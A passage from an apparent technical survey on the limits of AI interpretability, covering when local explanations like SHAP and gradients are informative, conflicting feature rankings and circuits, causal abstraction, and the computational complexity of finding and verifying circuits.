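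SHAP can also come with a guarantee if people use it differently. Scientists often average the size of each feature's scores over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a feature can score exactly zero on every input in the data and still affect the output. In their example the data form a ring, but SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average also covers points off the ring. They proved that people can then safely discard a feature with a low average.

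### Whether an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) extend the argument beyond feature attribution. They ask what a reader can rule out after seeing an explanation. The reader starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. Seeing the model's output on an input x₀ eliminates every function with a different output there, leaving a smaller set, F_predict. The explanation may eliminate more, leaving F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would be correct.

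An explanation must rule out more than a few of the functions a model could be computing to be useful. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out only the trees that jump at exactly that point.

The definition therefore compares the outputs that functions in the two sets can give on other inputs. On a random sample of n inputs, each function produces a list of outputs. An explanation is *informative* if, with probability above zero, some function in F_predict produces a list that no function in F_explain can produce. It is *uninformative* if, on practically every sample, every list that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

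The first version of the work, from 2025, used *Rademacher complexity* instead, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on random inputs. An explanation counted as informative if F_explain had a lower complexity than F_predict. Any explanation that meets this older standard also meets the new one, but some meet only the new one. For example, learning that a tree never outputs anything between −0.1 and 0.1 rules out many lists of outputs, but it doesn't lower the complexity, because trees match random labels best by giving extreme outputs. The new definition makes the negative results stronger because an explanation has to rule out less to count as informative.

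The main results are as follows:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both steepness and curvature; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
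| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous and differentiable functions | Trees with a depth limit; functions with a limit on steepness |

The proofs of the negative results all change a function only at inputs outside the sample. For gradients, the proof takes any function in F_predict and bends it in a region around x₀ too small to contain any sampled inputs. The function then has the required gradient at x₀ and keeps the same outputs on the sample. This works even if the reader knows that the model is almost a straight line, because tiny ripples can give it any gradient at a single point.

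SHAP scores depend on a much larger part of the input space, but only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. If features are continuous, a random sample will almost never contain such an input. A deep enough tree can give each sampled input its own tiny region, with any output, without changing the scores. The same holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. SHAP recovers each tree's contribution at x₀ exactly, but the contributions could be completely different for an applicant who earns one cent more.

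The assumption that features are continuous matters because many features in real data are yes/no answers or small whole numbers. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, provided the data can fall in every cell.

The positive results require extra knowledge about the model. Suppose the gradient is 2 percentage points per $1,000 of income, and the reader also knows that this rate can't change by more than 0.1 for each further $1,000. An extra $5,000 must then raise the output by between 8.75 and 11.25 points. Without that limit, the gradient guarantees nothing about the effect of an extra $5,000, or even an extra dollar. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2^K regions, so if it has to match enough sampled outputs, it can't also be adjusted to match the explanation.

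The extra knowledge can also come with the explanation. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient together with a certificate that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of x₀. The pair is informative even for a class of functions in which a gradient alone is not. A counterfactual becomes informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer input must then get the original outcome. Programs that search for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee this.

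### How much the definition demands

The definition treats an explanation as informative only if it lets a reader rule something out with certainty, and the result for anchors shows how strict this is. If a model approves 95% of applicants who satisfy a rule, someone who predicts approval for each of them will be right 95% of the time. The anchor is still uninformative under the definition, because any particular group of these applicants might all belong to the other 5%.

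Ordinary testing would fail the same standard. A differentiable function can match a model's outputs on a million known applicants and do anything between them, so even a million outputs would count as uninformative. But if a model is right for 99% of a million applicants chosen at random, it is very probably right for about 99% of similar applicants. Günther and colleagues show that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help either, but their result also concerns certainty, so it doesn't conflict with the statistical guarantee for averaged SHAP scores. The negative results limit what a reader can conclude about the worst-case error but don't rule out estimating the average error.

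Certainty is sometimes the right standard. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be good enough for debugging or exploring data, but not when someone has to rely on a single explanation, such as one they have a legal right to.

The positive results are weaker than the word "informative" suggests. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out one list of outputs on some samples. For trees of depth 20, the proof for SHAP uses samples of about a million inputs, so the information may have no practical use. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not show what the information is or how to extract it.

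They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. Their theorems support this but don't quite prove it, because they cover classes of functions rather than individual models. Every actual decision tree has a finite depth, and the positive results apply to a reader who knows that depth. A complex model could therefore have informative explanations if its owner published enough facts about it, although for a large network the limit on steepness or curvature may be too loose to help.

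The theorems also mainly concern numerical data in tables. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models for future work. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a feature that records whether a word is present has only two. Both groups consider one fixed model at a time, so they don't address the problem that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines, that equally good models can rank the same features in opposite orders.

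### Methods that look inside the model

Both groups treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, so their theorems do not directly cover mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by the computations of its internal parts. However, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations to score both inputs and internal components.

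The later layers of a network compute a function of the values that the earlier layers produce, so scoring a neuron by its gradient on one prompt is a gradient explanation of that function. Some of the same problems should therefore apply to these scores. Without a limit on how fast the gradient changes, a neuron's score guarantees nothing about its effect on a slightly different prompt.

Access to the weights can also supply what the input-output methods lack. A proof from the weights that the output never changes faster than a certain rate is the kind of fact that makes a local explanation informative. An explanation of a mechanism may apply to every input on which the model uses it, instead of a single point.

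The definition of informativeness can't measure what such an explanation achieves. A researcher who has all the weights already knows which function the model computes, so F contains only that function and an explanation can't rule anything out. By this definition, "it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is uninformative to anyone who has the nine numbers of the toy network, even if they haven't noticed the pattern. The theorems of Günther and colleagues are about readers who lack information, but people who study a network's weights struggle to understand information they already have.

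## The argument that many explanations fit equally well

Several incompatible explanations of a network may pass every test, even if the person testing them has all of the network's weights. A short explanation that looks faithful may therefore still be wrong. Researchers have found versions of this problem in both feature rankings and mechanistic interpretability.

### Equally good models that rank features differently

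Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from a tax return, and the two figures never differ by more than 1%. Model A computes a credit score as 0.9 times the payslip figure plus 0.1 times the tax figure. Model B swaps the two weights. Their scores never differ by more than about 1%, so past loan records are unlikely to favour one model over the other. But SHAP assigns the payslip figure about nine times as much importance as the tax figure in model A, and the reverse in model B.

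*The Attribution Impossibility* contains a proof that no ranking of features by importance can avoid this conflict. It defines three properties:

- *Faithful*: one feature ranks above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- *Complete*: for any two features, one ranks above the other.

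A set of models has the *Rashomon property* if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher score and some other model gives the second a higher score. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. (Some researchers use the fact that many models are equally good to look for a simple one among them.)

Models A and B have this property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two income figures first. If that is the payslip figure, a stable ranking also puts it first for model B. This contradicts faithfulness, because a ranking faithful to model B puts the tax figure first. Starting with the tax figure leads to the same contradiction with model A.

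With faithfulness defined this way, the proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to A must put the payslip figure first, and one faithful to B must put the tax figure first, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both, even if it leaves some features unranked. The three-way conflict makes more sense if a faithful ranking is one that never reverses the model's order. A ranking that ties the two figures is then faithful to both models, so giving up completeness resolves the conflict.

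The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models with different random seeds, average each feature's scores, and report a tie when the difference between two features' averages could easily be due to chance. The bank can keep using its original model, because the others are only used to produce the explanation. However, the average describes what such models typically do, which may differ from what the bank's model does. If the bank uses model A, a tie would not show that A relies mostly on payslips, which matters to an applicant whose payslip figure contains a typing error.

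The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the theorem, which assumes only the Rashomon property. The proof doesn't establish that actual models have this property. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally good model with the scores swapped. Real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable, but *The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The problem doesn't arise if the features are uncorrelated, or if training always produces the same model.

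The size of the effect is harder to predict. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model, the dominant feature's score under a simple formula is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other feature's, where ρ is their correlation. The predicted ratio is 5.3 when ρ is 0.9, but in simulations the trees used the dominant feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on the trees' depth.

A single model can still have a short, faithful explanation despite the theorem. Model A's formula is one. A and B are different models, so their explanations should differ. But it would be a mistake to conclude from A's ranking that payslips predict repayment better than tax returns do.

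### Many explanations of a single network

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability can determine a unique explanation of one fixed network. Like the toy network with nine numbers, the network they trained outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to try every possible circuit.

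They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's parts that produce the behaviour. They ran each candidate with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer for every input. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted its activations (the values it computes). On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels.

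They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To find where the network might carry out these steps, they used *interchange interventions*, in which they ran the network on one input, replaced some units' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Of the ways to match steps to units, 159 passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

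Together, the two searches produced over 45,000 explanations of a network that computes one of the simplest functions. Larger networks had more explanations, and the median number from the circuit search rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

The problem is probably smaller than these counts imply. Apart from some random noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so the tests are easy to pass. Two circuits also count as different if one just has an extra connection that has no effect. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed, which is harder to dismiss.

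Similar results exist for language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They searched for a circuit that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Both choose the right name every time, and deleting either one reduces the accuracy of the rest of the model to about 46%, no better than guessing.

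The second circuit can do the task alone, but deleting the first circuit, which removes only about 7% of the second, leaves the model unable to do it. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are important despite being few, or the rest of the model interferes. The test is also fairly lenient, because a circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if its probabilities are quite different from the full model's.

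Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three small language models as they answered two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower?" Copying in the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step's question could change the answer from Paris to France. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of these neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 together changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

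Some of these alternatives may describe duplicate mechanisms within the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the language model Llama-2 7B has several interchangeable pathways that produce the same answer in parallel. If so, explanations that describe different pathways don't conflict, and the full explanation is that the model does the same thing in several places. Two algorithms that assign different meanings to the same units are a more serious problem.

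### How any algorithm can fit any network

The steps of an algorithm often don't correspond to individual units in a network, so researchers re-encode a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and look for the algorithm's variables in the re-encoded numbers. If interchange interventions on these numbers always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm counts as a *causal abstraction* of the network, which roughly means that the network carries it out.

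Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
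- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because the activations in each layer identify the input. The map can therefore act as a lookup table from each set of activations to the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. This makes the map correct on ordinary runs, even if the network never computes the variable.

An intervention replaces the looked-up value with one from another input, which usually gives a combination that no single input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and it can use any that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough suitable activations to give each combination its own, because the inputs can be listed one by one and the suitable activations are too numerous to list.

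Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same kind of task as Chen and colleagues, in which the model must identify who receives something. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the interventions had the predicted effect essentially every time, even in models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the map itself must have been doing the computation.

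Allowing only linear maps is one way to make the test meaningful again. In these experiments, such maps could rotate or reflect the activations but not bend them. In the largest model, the linear map's success then rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and it would miss anything encoded another way.

Another option is to prefer simpler maps. As training went on, simpler maps fit well enough, which suggests the model was coming to represent the variable itself. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit.

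A third option is to require the map to work on new cases. A map trained on one set of names had low success on new names. This restriction seems the most convincing, because a lookup table can fit the cases used to build it without capturing anything the model does in general.

The map's length also affects whether an explanation is surveyable. "The network checks the order of the names" is short, but a reader also needs the map to verify it. If the map is a lookup table covering every possible input, the explanation as a whole is far too long to read.

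### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

This is a good reply to the results about duplicate circuits. Chen and colleagues regard the circuits they found as meaningful, but say that none of them should count as *the* mechanism. An account of one circuit can be true and useful if nobody treats it as complete. Such an account isn't enough for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour, because disabling one circuit may leave another that does the same thing.

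The reply doesn't work for the lookup tables of Sutter and colleagues. They fail on new names, so they don't predict the model's behaviour and fail the practical standard too.

For explanations that fit the evidence equally well but disagree about the mechanism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing by *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They mention a case in which two groups of researchers published conflicting explanations of the same small model. Their virtues include:

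- *Simplicity*: the explanation has few parts or a short description.
- *Unification*: it accounts for many observations together, instead of treating each one separately.
- *Fruitfulness*: it predicts observations that were not available when someone came up with it.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small change to the explanation would improve its fit to the data by more than it adds in complexity.

The lookup tables do poorly on fruitfulness for the same reason as before. They are also suspiciously adaptable, because a different table would support a different algorithm just as well.

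Simplicity is less decisive, partly because researchers have yet to settle on a measure of it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. The explanation with the fewest parts may not be the one that takes the fewest bits to describe. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Training rewards a network for low error, so the simplest description of what it does may not be the true one.

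Unification depends on finding parts that a model reuses in an informative way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, are much the same for unrelated tasks, so they reveal little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also differ between examples of the same task.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) goes further and argues that each network has its own unique explanation, which researchers try to recover. It adapts an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not approximately true. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts new data well must have learned something about the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's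 activations layer by layer probably describes what it learned.

Predicting the activations in every layer is a stricter test than reproducing the output, and it would probably eliminate many rival explanations. The argument gives a reason to think that a network contains some real structure, but it doesn't show that only one description of it is correct. If two explanations both predict the activations, researchers can look for an input or an intervention on which they disagree. They could try every input in the networks of Méloux and colleagues, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

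## The argument that explanations cannot be found or checked in practice

Even if a network has a short and faithful explanation, someone has to find it and check it. Computer scientists have proved limits on both tasks. The strongest limits hold no matter how much time a computer has, but they don't apply to ordinary networks. For ordinary networks, the limits concern how fast the work grows with the size of the network.

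### Undecidability

A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that most questions about what programs do are undecidable. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's output for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "refused". Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints "refused" if the checker's answer is "never", and otherwise stops without printing anything. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. Whether a program behaves as an explanation states is a property of the same kind, so no program can check every explanation of every program.

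*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to alignment, which is whether an AI system does what its designers intend. The paper represents the designers' intentions as a function that approves or rejects each output. No program can decide, for every AI system, whether this function would approve all of the system's outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses related theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways.

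Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, it's easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints "refused".

The theorem also does not apply to a fixed network, because the network does a set amount of computation on an input of limited length and so always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs. Nobody could build the self-defeating program as such a network, because it would have to run the checker inside its own computation, and the checker has to run the whole network many times.

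This check is possible only in principle. At a billion prompts a second, trying all 10^40 ten-word prompts would take about 3 × 10^23 years. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a checker that can only run the model must try every prompt in the worst case, since the one bad prompt may be the last one it tries. A faster method has to use the model's internal structure or cover only a set of prompts that has a simple description.

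Undecidability returns when a network runs in a loop with no limit on time or memory. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so the software usually stops it after a fixed number of tokens. But Melo and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that an agent can call the model repeatedly. They propose building systems that always reach a final state within a set number of steps. Such a system could also run the approving function on each output and replace any rejected output with a safe default.

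A step limit makes the question decidable, but Melo and colleagues accept that answering it may still take far too long. The filter guarantees approved outputs if someone can write the approving function, but it explains nothing about the model. Actual computers also have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is technically decidable, and the practical concern is how long the answer takes.

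### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The number of steps needed to search every subset of a network's neurons grows much faster. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10^90.

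Harder problems fall into several classes:

- *NP* contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. An example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Finding such a choice may take very long, but checking one is easy. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as these.
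- *coNP* contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, such as whether a formula is true for every choice.
- *Σ₂ᵖ*, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems that ask whether something exists that works in every case. Even checking a proposed solution may be a coNP-complete problem.
- *#P* contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

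The hardness results below rest on standard assumptions, chiefly that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method.

### The same questions for different models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare types of model. They considered decision diagrams (a generalization of decision trees), linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, and neural networks. All the features are yes/no facts. For a bank's model, their questions would be as follows:

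| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k of the facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
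| How many possible applicants with these facts would the model approve? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The nearest counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses a decision. In a linear model, one can find it by ranking the facts by how far changing each would move the total towards the threshold, then changing them in that order until the decision flips. This method can fail in a network, where the effect of changing one fact depends on the others. The NP-completeness result helps explain why programs that search for counterfactuals can rarely guarantee finding the nearest one.

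Checking an explanation can be hard too. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a low income and a missed payment were enough for a refusal, whatever else was in the application. If the model is a decision diagram, a program can check this quickly. If it is a neural network with 100 binary features, one counterexample would refute the claim, but confirming it may require searching all 2^98 (about 3 × 10^29) combinations of the other features.

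Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. Networks are less interpretable than decision diagrams by this measure, but the comparison between decision diagrams and linear models depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and it doesn't measure whether people can survey a model. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision diagrams, yet anyone could do it for the clinic's three-question tree.

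Some of the hardness also comes from asking for exact answers. Counting exactly how many applicants a network would approve is #P-complete. But running the network on 10,000 random applicants who match the stated facts will usually estimate the proportion it approves to within one percentage point, however large the network is.

### Finding a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's internal parts. They studied networks made entirely of simple layers, which also make up part of every standard language model. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network without the other neurons. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so they asked whether there is one with at most a given number of neurons.

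For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but may have to search through a vast number of candidates. For all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking a proposed circuit requires confirming that it agrees with the model on every possible input. A global explanation of this kind is therefore harder to find than a local one, in the sense of computational complexity.

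Searching for a circuit by trying every set of ten neurons takes about 2.6 × 10^23 tests in a network of 1,000 neurons, and ten billion times as many in a network of 10,000. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no method can keep the search's growth moderate as networks get larger, even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small.

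They also ruled out several kinds of approximation. No polynomial-time method can always find a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. It also doesn't help to let a method be wrong in a few cases, wrong with a small probability, or occasionally slow.

These results don't rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. They also cover only circuits that give exactly the same output as the network. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matches for future work, which is a large gap because researchers usually accept them.

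Some questions about a network's parts are easy to answer. Running the network on two sets of pictures is enough to find the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and to none in the other. One can also test whether an output stays the same after removing each possible combination of neurons from a short list, since a list of 20 has only about a million combinations.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

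Adolfi and colleagues identified a weaker kind of circuit that a computer can find quickly. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known *breaking point*, a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. To find one for a single input, a computer can list the neurons in any order and remove them from one end. Removing none leaves the output unchanged and removing all of them normally changes it, so somewhere in between, removing one more neuron must change the output. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

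*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two inputs, x and y, and six parts. Part 1 copies y, and parts 2 and 3 both copy x. Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals y.

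When both inputs are 1, the six parts output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the network outputs 1. Removing parts from the end of the list, the search goes as follows:

1. Remove parts 4 to 6. Three parts still output 1, so the network's output is still 1.
2. Remove part 3 as well. Only two parts now output 1, so the output changes to 0.

The search returns parts 1 to 3 as the circuit, with part 3 as its breaking point, even though part 1 alone would have been enough. If the search removes parts from the other end, removing parts 1 to 3 changes the output, and so does removing part 1 alone. The search then returns the whole network, with part 1 as the breaking point.

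A quasi-minimal circuit therefore identifies one neuron that matters within it, but it may also contain any number of neurons that don't, so it can be as hard to survey as the original network. Removing the neurons that seem least important first may give a smaller circuit, but this isn't guaranteed.

A widely used method for finding circuits tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues point out that it runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. They think it mostly finds quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results often include unnecessary parts and vary so much between tasks.

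### Proving that a network has a property

*Formal verification* is a way to check a claim about a network without trying every input. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim, and tries either to prove the claim for the whole range or to find a counterexample. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks whose units replace negative values with zero.

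The difficulty arises because each unit can either pass its value on or output zero. If a unit does the same thing for every input in the range, the verifier can treat it as a linear step. If it might do either, the verifier may have to consider both cases separately, and 50 such units can produce up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The best verifiers first calculate limits on each unit's value, which often settle the claim before there are too many cases to check.

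Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. An early test used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same problems now have a time limit of 116 seconds.

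The winning verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Most networks in the competition had fewer than 10 million parameters, and the largest had 138 million. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 20,000 times as many as the largest.

Many of the claims were also modest, such as that an image keeps its label if each pixel's brightness changes by at most 1/255. One set of problems used transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the proposers had to make them shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters. The 94% success rate also depends on which problems people submitted. Outside the competition, the winning verifier was tested on 60,000 claims about six image classifiers trained to make such claims provable. It ran out of time on 5% of the claims, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

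Verification for language models so far works on single layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed limits for individual attention layers in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. These layers combine information from different places in the text.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests a common way of explaining models on GPT-2. Researchers train a more readable network to imitate one layer of a model, then base their explanation on this replacement. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to compute an upper bound on how far the replacement and the original layer can differ anywhere in a region around a sentence, including versions of the sentence with synonyms. They found substantial differences in every layer, and larger ones in later layers. A search for inputs on which the two differ greatly confirmed this trend,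 so it was not only a result of the verifier's imprecision.

Retraining one replacement reduced the guaranteed limit on the difference by about 90%. Even so, when the wording changed, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the replacement's 20 most active features. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself may be responsible, because changing one word to a synonym altered its next-token prediction 21% of the time. They would like to combine the guarantees for separate layers into one for the whole model, but the region they could verify for the layer they retrained was about five times too small.

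### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits that are guaranteed to match a network throughout a region of inputs. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount in that region. The method starts with the whole network and removes a part whenever the verifier can still complete the proof without it.

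They compared this with an ordinary method that tests each removal only on sample inputs. Across four small image networks, all of the verified circuits stayed close to the network throughout the region, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of the ordinary ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. For pictures of everyday objects, they averaged about 19 parts, compared with 16 for the ordinary method. Each of these verified circuits took about 50 minutes to find, while the ordinary method took a quarter of a second.

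The number of proofs required depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with n parts, a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log₂ n proofs. Making sure that no single part can be removed takes up to about n² proofs, and each proof may be very slow. Even then, it may be possible to remove several parts together. In the toy network, removing any one of parts 1 to 3 can break the circuit, but removing parts 2 and 3 together never does.

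This can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. In that case, one pass through the parts is enough to find a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. The main condition Hadad and colleagues give for this is that the circuit also stays faithful when the parts outside it take the values they would have on other inputs in the region.

Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Hadad and colleagues looked for *blocking sets*, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a part from every blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit. Finding this selection is NP-complete, but existing software often does it quickly. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Some of their circuits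 were exactly this size, so they were provably the smallest.

### Whether trained networks are hard cases

NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network. Researchers can prove it by building networks that encode difficult puzzles. For instance, one set of problems in the verification competition consists of networks with one hidden layer, each built from a logical formula. Each network can produce a certain output only if its formula has a solution, so a method that quickly verified every such network would also solve SAT quickly. Trained networks have no obvious reason to contain puzzles like these.

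SAT is often much easier in practice than in the worst case. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers on large formulas from hardware and software design, although every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. Adolfi and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this by translating the search for a circuit on one input into SAT. The search for a circuit that must work on all inputs can't be translated the same way unless the two levels of difficulty turn out to be the same. Similarly, finding the best possible weights for a network is NP-hard in general, but training usually finds good ones.

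Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large, and small changes in the analysis can give quite different results. This is fairly weak evidence, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Hadad and colleagues found provably smallest circuits, which shows that the task is manageable for at least some trained networks, though those networks were tiny compared with a language model.

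The hardness results would matter more if someone wanted to make a network hard to check. A tool called Relusplitter, which supplied some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network to make its properties harder to verify without changing the function it computes. A network that computes a simple function can therefore still be hard to check.

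## The argument that learned systems are irreducibly complex

The hardness results may not apply to trained networks, but other, less formal arguments are specifically about them. These arguments are based on physics, biology and philosophy, and their conclusion is that learning produces systems too complex for anyone to explain.

### Computational irreducibility

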